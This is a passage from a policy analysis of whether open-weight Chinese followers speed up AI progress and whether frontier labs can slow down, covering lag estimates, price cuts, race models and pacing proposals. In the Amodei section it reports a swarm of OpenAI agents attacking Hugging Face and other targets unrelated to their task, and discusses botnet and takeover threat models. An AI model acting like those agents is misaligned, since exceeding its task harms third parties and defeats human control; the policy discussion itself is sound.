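Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap on Artificial Analysis' main index grew by 15 points between October and early December, but 9 of those points came from the change of tests. 祁 thinks the new tests may have exposed a weakness that the old ones missed. If so, the weakness was there all along and isn't evidence that the gap has grown.

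The other 6 points are better evidence, but they came from the release of Claude Fable 5.2, and Moonshot had not yet had time to respond to it. The gap always widens when a leader releases a new model. Comparing one follower release with the next avoids this problem, and by that measure Moonshot's lag fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Anthropic had been accelerating for about a year by then. If only the leaders had sped up, the catch-up model would predict a longer lag than before, so the shorter lag is weak evidence that Moonshot sped up too. But this is only one release, and it doesn't show how far ahead the leaders' private models were. 祁 also accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in research speed. The next flagship models from Moonshot and Z.ai will be more informative, particularly if they take five or six months to match the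 leaders on a scale that hasn't changed.

### Where Lambert and Denain differ

Lambert and JS Denain discussed self-improvement in September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lambert said Denain probably leaned slightly more than he did toward the faster scenarios, although both were very uncertain. Lambert wanted to know how much of the growing alarm inside the labs came from new evidence and how much from changes in their culture.

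Denain agreed that the companies' published figures were not strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. The most striking figure was from OpenAI, which reported that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, was doubling every month. Even that growth might be partly due to the figures leaving out earlier use of ChatGPT. But Denain thought the public evidence on AI progress, together with the general case for a feedback loop, was already enough to take the possibility seriously.

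Denain didn't think insiders had seen anything decisive, but said an early warning might be a sudden jump in the measures pretraining teams use internally, before it appeared in finished models. Two months later, Denain helped write METR's analysis of the sudden change in OpenAI's pretraining loss. That change resembles the warning Denain described, unless gw is right that OpenAI was only making up for two slow years.

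Lambert also expects closed laboratories to pull ahead, but mainly for other reasons. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he was surprised that they had not already done so, given how much more compute they have. He thinks their clearest advantage will come from people who use tools such as Claude Code and Codex at work, because the companies may be able to train their models directly on those users' feedback. He also expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. If he is right, followers could automate their research as well as the leaders do and still fall behind for lack of users and money.

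## Do open weights and followers speed up AI progress overall?

The simple model of catching up holds the leader's growth rate fixed, but followers may change it. They could push leaders to work faster, or leave them with less money for research. Speeding up the frontier is different from spreading existing abilities faster, though people often call both "faster AI progress".

The difference between shortening the lag and speeding up the frontier matters most over several years. If open weights cut the time before ordinary users get a frontier ability from eight months to four, those users gain four months of progress once, and afterwards they improve only as fast as the frontier does. If followers instead made the frontier advance 10 percent faster, everyone would gain about 1.2 months of extra progress every year, which would add up to more than four months after a little over three years.

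### Bostrom's argument about openness

The 2017 journal version of Bostrom's paper treats the two effects separately. Bostrom defines openness as releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, which shares more of the method than open weights do. He expected openness to speed the spread of existing techniques only slightly in the short run, because so much AI research was already public.

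Over a period long enough for new research, progress also depends on incentives. Firms may fund less research if they can't profit from it. This worry goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that temporary monopoly profits reward innovation. Bostrom answered that some incentives would survive. Copying takes time, so the originator can use an idea before its competitors do, even if it publishes everything. Firms also do research so they can keep understanding other people's work, and researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. Openness saves the cost of dealing with patents, too.

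Bostrom's answer depends on whether developers choose openness or are forced into it. If a law or a strong norm forced it on all of them, he thought progress might speed up or slow down. If one laboratory chose it alone, and would not have spent the income it gave up on research, he thought progress would probably speed up, especially if the work was theoretical. But he also cited a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which even a philanthropist's free inventions can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

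Today's market includes both cases. Moonshot chooses to publish its weights, but a leader whose outputs other companies distil without permission is closer to a firm under an imposed rule. Bostrom's more hopeful conclusion therefore applies better to what followers publish than to what they copy from leaders.

Bostrom considered how openness would affect speed, competition and outside involvement in the long run. Faster progress would bring the benefits sooner, which matters a great deal to people now alive, since almost 1 percent of them die each year. It would also leave less time to prepare. Safety research is likely to be fairly open anyway, so it would gain less from extra openness than other AI research and could fall behind. But he expected a marginal increase in openness to affect speed modestly at most, and he gave these effects little weight.

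He gave much more weight to how close the race would be. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be near the front when advanced AI arrives. A leader that needed six more months to make its system safe might then lose its lead to someone less careful. He thought closer competition would also make it harder for the world to coordinate, though he saw a benefit in making it harder for a small group to monopolise the gains. He considered outside involvement more clearly good, because outsiders may notice risks that a project's own staff overlook.

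Early openness does little to make the final race closer, because information released long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway. A project could also start open and close later, so its early openness doesn't guarantee that it would share advanced AI.

### The inverted U

Other industries offer evidence on Schumpeter's worry. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U. In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Competition reduces the profits of level firms, so each has more reason to get ahead. A firm that is behind already earns nothing, and competition reduces what it would earn by drawing level, so it has less reason to try. When competition is weak, most industries have level firms, so more competition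 raises innovation overall. When competition is strong, level firms don't stay level for long and most industries have one firm behind, so more competition lowers innovation overall.

Write π for the leader's profit and Δ for the strength of competition, which runs from 1/2 when level firms collude fully to 1 when they don't collude at all. The follower copies the leader at a rate h without spending anything, and research at a rate n costs n²/2. Each level firm then innovates at the rate

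n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

and a firm that is behind does its own research at the rate

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

Stronger competition raises n₀ and lowers n₋₁. The model assumes that the gap can never exceed one step, so a firm that is already ahead has nothing to gain from further research, and the frontier moves only when a level firm innovates. Its average speed is

2n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h).

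With an invented value of 0.5 for π, these formulas give the following number of frontier advances per 100 units of time.

| Copying rate (h) | Full collusion (Δ = 0.5) | Partial collusion (Δ = 0.75) | No collusion (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.9 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| 0.3 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 39.5 |
| 1 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 22.7 | 29.3 |

The inverted U appears across the second row and also down every column, where some copying speeds up the frontier and a lot of copying slows it. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) reached a similar result with gaps of any size between firms. A little imitation almost always raises growth, because it brings firms level more often and they then have to innovate to get ahead. As imitation becomes extremely easy, growth falls to zero.

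The 2005 paper studied 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked at margins of around 5 percent. Successful innovation can weaken competition, so the paper also looked at changes in competition caused by privatisations, merger rulings and the European single market, and found the same curve.

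Later studies have found mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, cite one that found a negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data and another that found a positive one in Spain. They think the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", and that competition on average helps innovation more than it hurts. Both had worked on the earlier British research, and Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper.

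### Which side of the curve AI is on

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the level firms, since each can take the lead with its next model and lose it soon afterwards. That puts them on the rising side, where more competition means more research. Moonshot and Z.ai are closer to the firm that is behind, and if prices keep falling, they have less to gain from catching up. Fiercer competition could therefore speed up the leaders and discourage the followers. The 2005 model predicts that competition widens the average technology gap, and the British data fit that prediction.

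The 5 percent margin doesn't help place AI on the curve, because AI companies spend far ahead of their revenue and could report losses even with hardly any competition.

The pace of copying relative to innovation is more informative. In the first two rows of the table, a firm that is behind catches up at 0.2 to 0.7 times the rate at which tied firms pull ahead. In the lower two rows, the ratio is above 1.2. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, in a period when OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average. If each release counts as one step, the ratio is about 0.35. That is within the range of the first two rows, where copying makes only a modest difference, and well below the range where it badly slows the frontier. The comparison is crude, because releases vary in size and real leaders keep innovating while they are ahead.

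The model also assumes that firms can always pay for research that is worth doing, but AI laboratories may not be able to. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a study of prosecuted American cartels that found more innovation while the cartels operated than after the government broke them up, apparently because higher profits had eased a shortage of funds. But innovation rose substantially after the break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T. Lambert writes in Interconnects that "Only real AI revenue begets more investment". If so, a leader that loses revenue to copies may have to cut its research even when it has a strong incentive to do more.

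Leaders can also respond to copying in ways that do little to advance the frontier. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models an established company and a rival that distils from it. If the company can't reliably detect the distillation but can bring a distilled version to market cheaply enough, it can distil its own model and sell the cheaper version. This protects its sales but uses engineers and chips that could have gone into a better model. Leaders have focused on cost before. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

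### What others do with followers' work

DeepSeek's published methods are the best evidence that sharing speeds up progress. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's, including the same method for compressing the model's memory of earlier tokens. Moonshot could therefore use its own experiments to work on other problems.

Many more people came to work with such designs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracks Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their share to unaffiliated developers, community groups and, in 2025, Chinese companies. Mixture-of-experts designs, the type DeepSeek-V3 uses, became seven times as common. DeepSeek's work doesn't explain all of that growth, since the French company Mistral had released a popular open model of this type a year before V3.

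Much of this activity makes models cheaper to run, which helps them spread. The use of quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, grew fivefold. Developers also disclose less about their training data than they used to, which makes the growing number of public models harder to reproduce.

It is harder to tell how much leaders learn from followers. OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Moonshot can, and any method they adopt would speed up progress at the frontier without helping followers catch up. But they don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much they have borrowed.

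American product companies borrow more openly. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July 2026 that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. This can save money. Cursor, whose Composer 2 model started from a version of Kimi, estimated that having AI write a web browser from scratch cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with the job split between a Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8 (*maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*, 2026). Such products bring AI to more users and tasks, but they affect the frontier only indirectly, through their effect on the leading labs' sales and prices.

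### Price cuts after open releases

Prices fell sharply in the summer of 2026. The table gives list prices per million tokens. They come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), except those for Kimi K3, which come from *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Thompson, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | $0.14 | $0.28 |
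| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $3 | $15 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, after a temporary cut | $4 | $20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cuts to efficiency gains. The company had used GPT-5.6 to make the model itself cheaper to run, and a post on its forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, reports 20 percent lower serving costs and over 15 percent better token-generation efficiency. Even if those gains multiply, they lower costs by only about 30 percent, far less than Luna's 80 percent price cut. OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't list, but it probably also accepted a thinner margin.

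The pattern of the cuts also suggests pressure from open models. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent and the mid-range Terra by 20 percent, but left the price of its top model, Sol, unchanged. Luna had the closest cheap substitutes. Woolf notes that at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

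But the two American leaders were also competing with each other. Woolf describes a "clear tit-for-tat" between them, and both launched cheaper models on 22 September. He doubts that this rivalry alone explains an 80 percent cut. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were raising prices. In *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 龚 (2026) reports that Kimi K3's output price was more than 3.5 times its predecessor's and that DeepSeek had announced a large increase. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol cost less per token than Kimi K3.

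### Margins and investment

Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, customers will treat models as interchangeable and the leading labs' margins will collapse. They don't fully share this fear, and say their outlook for frontier models is less gloomy than readers might expect. But they take the possibility more seriously than they would have in January 2025, because hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the tasks that drove the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue.

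Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks the frontier laboratories will be fine. Downloading a model saves a company the cost of research, which is fixed, but not the cost of running the model, which grows with sales. If it costs 50 cents to generate the tokens behind each dollar of revenue, $100 million of revenue costs $50 million to serve. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a cheaper answer. Kimi K3's price per output token was half of Sol's in July, but it reportedly used significantly more tokens. If it needed twice as many output tokens for the same answer, the output would cost the same.

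The price cuts since then support Thompson on costs, because OpenAI was able to go below Kimi K3's price. They don't settle the question of margins, because a company that matches a rival's price may earn less on each task than before. However, both leaders kept charging a premium for their top models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra launched in September at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as Fable 5 in June, although Anthropic cut its charge for rereading earlier input by 75 percent. If the best margins are on models that nobody has matched, close followers give leaders a strong reason to keep improving their models.

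Total revenue also depends on how many tokens customers use. According to Woolf, the average cost per token on Vercel, a service through which developers reach many models, fell to 43.3 percent of its April level by October, while total spending there rose. Customers must therefore have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens as in April.

Growth like this can make up for faster copying. Suppose an advance earns its developer an extra $1 billion for each month that nobody can match it. If followers take four months to match it instead of eight, the extra revenue falls from $8 billion to $4 billion, but a doubling of the market would make up the difference. Anthropic's market has grown much faster than that. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the company has added over $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, while, by their measure, open models were catching up faster than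 ever.

Investment has also kept rising. When R1 appeared in January 2025, investors feared that cheap models would end the boom in AI spending, and shares fell sharply before recovering. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still spent about $410 billion on capital projects that year, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans Fortune reported in October 2026 total as much as $740 billion for this year, about 80 percent more.

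So cheap followers did not end the spending boom, but that doesn't mean they sped up frontier research. Data centres serve customers as well as researchers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can rent theirs to people running open models. Cheaper AI might increase that business while reducing what OpenAI or Anthropic can afford to spend on the next model. We also can't tell from the totals what the four companies would have spent if DeepSeek had never released anything.

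Bond markets have reacted differently to open and closed models, though it isn't clear why. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) studied 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Open models may lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, or investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people. The sample is small, and other news could have moved yields at the same time. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive shifted about equally around both kinds of release, so forecasters did not seem to think that open models affected the pace differently from closed ones.

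### Who sets the pace

None of these data separate the effect of followers from other changes at the same time. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the early era of language models to 120 and then to 51. Pressure from open models could explain that, but so could the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, bigger budgets, or AI that helps with research. Frequent releases also don't always mean faster progress. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud, and OpenAI replaced it within a week. And when a leading lab releases a finished model sooner, it advances the public frontier without having learned anything new.

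The timing suggests that followers were not the main cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in frontier progress to April 2024, nine months before R1 alarmed investors. The effect of open weights alone is even harder to identify, because a closed follower such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max also puts pressure on the leaders' prices. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models but let them keep selling access, comparing the leaders' prices and releases before and after the ban would come closer to isolating the effect of open weights.

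Leading labs also speed up progress. In November 2026 Amodei acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy of setting an example on safety. He said the example has more force when the company leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

When a leader speeds up, its followers eventually do too. In the simple model of catching up, followers end up improving exactly as fast as the leader, and their own research affects only how far behind they stay.

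## Can a leader slow down with followers close behind?

Followers end up matching a leader's pace when it speeds up, but they don't have to slow down when the leader does. A lab that wants more time for safety therefore has to consider who might overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

### A race in which safety costs speed

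In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill at building AI counts compared with skipping precautions. If µ is small, dropping its precautions helps a team more than any advantage in skill could.

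Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That would be worth about s − Δ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ/e,

so this is the most safety the leader can choose without tempting the second team to undercut it (up to the maximum of 1). A leader with twice the lead can afford twice the safety, and one facing twice the enmity can afford half.

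If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
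| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk throughout the table, partly because they bring the top two closer together. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams goes from two to five. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

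In this model, ignorance about capabilities is always safest. Published weights reduce that ignorance because anyone can download a follower's model and test it, though followers know much less about what the leaders have in private. But when all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two affects the winner's caution. The top two today are probably both American, so a Chinese follower in third place wouldn't affect the leader's caution. That follower would matter if the top two agreed to slow down, because it would then be the nearest rival outside the agreement.

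The model also treats each team's capability as fixed and independent, so a leader that slows down has no effect on its rivals' capability. This assumption is a poor fit for followers that learn from the leader.

### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a close race between American and Chinese laboratories would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and would make both governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It therefore wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks tighter chip controls and curbs on distillation could bring. In its favourable scenario, an American company's 2028 advance doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if America is well ahead.

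The race model partly supports this. If a lead grows from six months to eighteen, the leader can maintain three times as much safety. But a campaign to hold a rival back may also increase enmity, and if enmity doubles while the lead triples, safety can rise by only 50%.

A lead over China also doesn't give a company a lead over its American rivals. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a small number of companies share the frontier, all of them American. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other, and each would lose its position if it slowed down alone. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, expects that the winner will have only a small lead and won't slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk of extinction.

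Anthropic's argument also depends on a Chinese lead being very dangerous. Anthropic cites AI surveillance in Xinjiang and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It adds that if a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking capabilities. Chinese laboratories also publish little about safety. By 2025, only 3 of the top 13 had released any safety evaluation results.

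These are reasons to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show how much Beijing could do with a lead of a given length. They also don't help much in comparing that danger with an accident in an American laboratory, because Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ mainly in how far ahead America is. Someone who thinks an accident is more likely could accept all of Anthropic's evidence and still prefer to slow down and give up some of the lead.

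### Amodei's three steps

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to think that America should use some of its time to slow down. He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

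He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them longer. Current models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and inspect its training methods as well as its finished models. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. In the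 third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step makes it possible to check other promises, but it barely slows Anthropic down, so it doesn't put the company at risk of being overtaken. Slowing down depends mostly on the second and third steps. This fits the race model, in which a team that gives up score on its own loses the race to the runner-up.

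In November, Amodei proposed that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Legislation would partly answer the complaint that companies should not decide how fast AI advances, but Anthropic would keep its interest in the outcome, because a company near the front has a lot to gain from rules that slow everyone down and preserve their current positions.

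Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, worked out what such rules might require. They describe four options:

- a temporary halt, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers;
- a minimum share of compute for customers, such as 70 percent, and another for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, such as 25 percent;
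- a ban on using AI for AI research unless the model finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk.

They prefer the last option in principle because it rewards a company for being safer, not just slower, but they think it would be the hardest for governments to run well. In their illustration, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and the risk limits could cut this to about 40 percent while America stayed ahead of China.

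Close followers complicate two of these options. Under the nine-month rule, a Chinese competitor four months behind could do its research with AI about five months more advanced than an American company would be allowed to use, though the competitor would have fewer chips to run it on. If companies devote 70 percent of their compute to customers, they keep selling the access that makes distillation possible. A company could hinder imitators more by releasing less, but that would also hurt its own customers.

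### Can compute make up for lost time?

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard objection to slowing down: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) takes this objection seriously but argues that America can slow down anyway. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to put AI to use. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which it would keep even if it gave up some of its few months' lead in research.

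Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Extra experiments and AI researchers bring diminishing returns, so the additional compute might make its research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5). If America had used up some of its lead on safety, it could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or use twice as much compute as China on research and pull ahead again.

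How far the leader would pull ahead depends on how much China learns from it. By the same square-root rule, doubling compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast. In the simple model of catching up, a leader that grows 1.4 times as fast as its follower does through its own research alone would settle about 2.3 months ahead (with b = 1 and s = 1.5), much less than the present four months.

Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many copies for business or defence. If China used half of its compute for research and America used the same amount, America would have about 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5).

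Parrack adds that a sprint may not be faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect their models and methods from foreign spies. A lead is worth little if a rival can quickly steal it, and the companies are not on track to stop a determined government from doing so.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when America can't. The leading American laboratory would need only 11 percent of America's compute to match all of China's, so it would probably not fall behind in compute. But it could lose its 3.5-fold advantage over its nearest rival. Full pooling would be enough to erase that advantage if the largest Chinese developer now has less than 29 percent of China's compute.

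A more serious objection is that export controls might fail, since the whole argument depends on America having more chips. If China's compute tripled and America's stayed the same, America's compute advantage would fall from nine times to three, and the advantage of its leading laboratory over China's would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2. The remaining objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. How serious this is depends on how quickly followers would advance without a fast leader to learn from.

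Anthropic cites other figures for the chips. In one analysis, Huawei produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that if America tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The gap between particular companies can be even larger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Parrack's smaller ratio of 3.5 presumably compares the American leader with a larger Chinese company.

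But the controls have gaps. They cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A country that plans to slow its research and rely on its compute has more reason to close these gaps than one that plans to move as fast as it can.

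Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese leaders can accept models one or two years behind America's as long as they use AI more widely in robots, drones and weapons. If so, they are less likely to rush to take the lead as soon as America slows down. But America could still fall behind in adoption, since slowing research would not slow China's use of AI. Parrack's form of pacing at least avoids making that worse, because it does not restrict deployment.

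### What followers would do without a fast leader

The lag measured today is between followers and a leader moving at full speed. In a LessWrong post of 1 December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a better question for pacing is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. They divide the capability of Chinese models into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The other is derived from America through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

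mtslive's *America First* made a similar suggestion in August. People who say that America can't slow down without China overtaking it often also say that Chinese progress depends on copying American models. If the copying matters that much, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too, with no need for a treaty. The essay calls this speculation, and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones.

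The simple model of catching up shows how much the answer could matter. Alder leads and improves at a rate of 2, with Birch and Cedar both four months behind. Birch gets half of its growth from its own research (b = 1, s = 1.5). Cedar relies more on imitation and gets only 15 percent of its growth from its own research (b = 0.3, s = 2.55). Alder then slows from 2 to 0.5.

| Months after the slowdown | Alder's capability relative to Birch's | Birch's lag | Alder's capability relative to Cedar's | Cedar's lag |
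|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 times | 4.0 months | 1.95 times | 4.0 months |
| 3 | 1.42 times | 4.4 months | 1.48 times | 4.6 months |
| 6 | 1.15 times | 3.3 months | 1.28 times | 5.8 months |
| 9 | 0.99 times | None | 1.18 times | 4.0 months |
| 12 | 0.87 times | None | 1.13 times | 3.0 months |

Birch overtakes Alder after about nine months, because it can grow at a rate of 1 without help while Alder grows at only 0.5. The table assumes that neither learns from the other after that. Cedar never overtakes Alder, because it has less and less to imitate as it gets closer. It settles about two months behind.

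In general, a leader can stay ahead indefinitely if it improves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. Alder could slow to half its original pace and stay ahead of Birch, or to 15 percent and stay ahead of Cedar. How far a leader can slow down therefore depends on b, which can't be inferred from the lag.

The lag can even be misleading during the slowdown. Five months in, Birch is nearly five months behind, further than when Alder slowed down. Yet Birch takes the lead less than four months later. The lag grows at first because Birch is working through levels that Alder passed at full speed, and Birch is moving more slowly than Alder did then. A government that watched only the lag would think the slowdown was going well. The capability gap would be a better warning, because it shrinks from the first day.

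Lifland and colleagues rely on such a warning when they argue that America could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. In the model, Alder's advantage over Birch falls to 1.15 times after six months. If Alder then returned to its old pace, it would take another five and a half months to regain half of the advantage it had lost.

They also estimate how long a complete halt could last. The raw American lead is about 4 to 8 months, but they think China would take approximately a year to catch up if America stopped, since so much of its progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. The model gives a simple formula for this. If a follower is L months behind and gets a share r of its growth from its own research, then after the leader stops it needs

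L × ln(1/r) / (1 − r)

months to draw level. A follower that learns nothing from the leader needs exactly L months, and one that does no research of its own never arrives. Birch would need about five and a half months and Cedar about nine.

If Chinese developers are four months behind, a catch-up time of one year implies that only about 6 percent of their growth comes from their own research. The implied share is about 20 percent if they are six months behind and about 42 percent if they are eight months behind. Six percent is hard to believe for companies whose engineering their American competitors openly study. So a one-year halt is plausible if the lag is near the top of the range, but probably too optimistic if it is four months.

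The lag may also grow on its own. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would give a halted leader a little over a year before a follower like Birch caught up, and about 20 months before one like Cedar did. But curbs on distillation would also reduce imitation and make a follower more like Birch, so some of the extra lead would disappear faster once the leader stopped.

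tilmanr and Schaeffer see this as a reason for American companies to slow down together if no deal with China is possible. They call this approach "Domestic-first Plan A", after the plan in AI 2040. In the original Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Developers make all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the frontier, and governments enforce the limits.

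Anthropic's strategy is for the leader to be far enough ahead that it can be careful. Plan A instead gives up the lead by sharing knowledge, and relies on verification to stop anyone from using that knowledge to race ahead. In the race model, many equal teams with full knowledge of each other would be close to the worst case, so Plan A depends entirely on enforcement.

A domestic version can't rely on that enforcement abroad, and Lifland and colleagues think it could gain at most a year or so, compared with years or even decades for an international deal. They still see reasons to start at home. The US government can act without anyone else's consent, officials would learn how to administer such rules, and China might follow because it also wants AI development to go safely.

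### What published weights add

If followers keep their models closed, an agreement to slow down only has to bind the few companies that can train frontier models, and auditors can work inside each of them. But published weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's, give many developers outside the agreement a model to build on.

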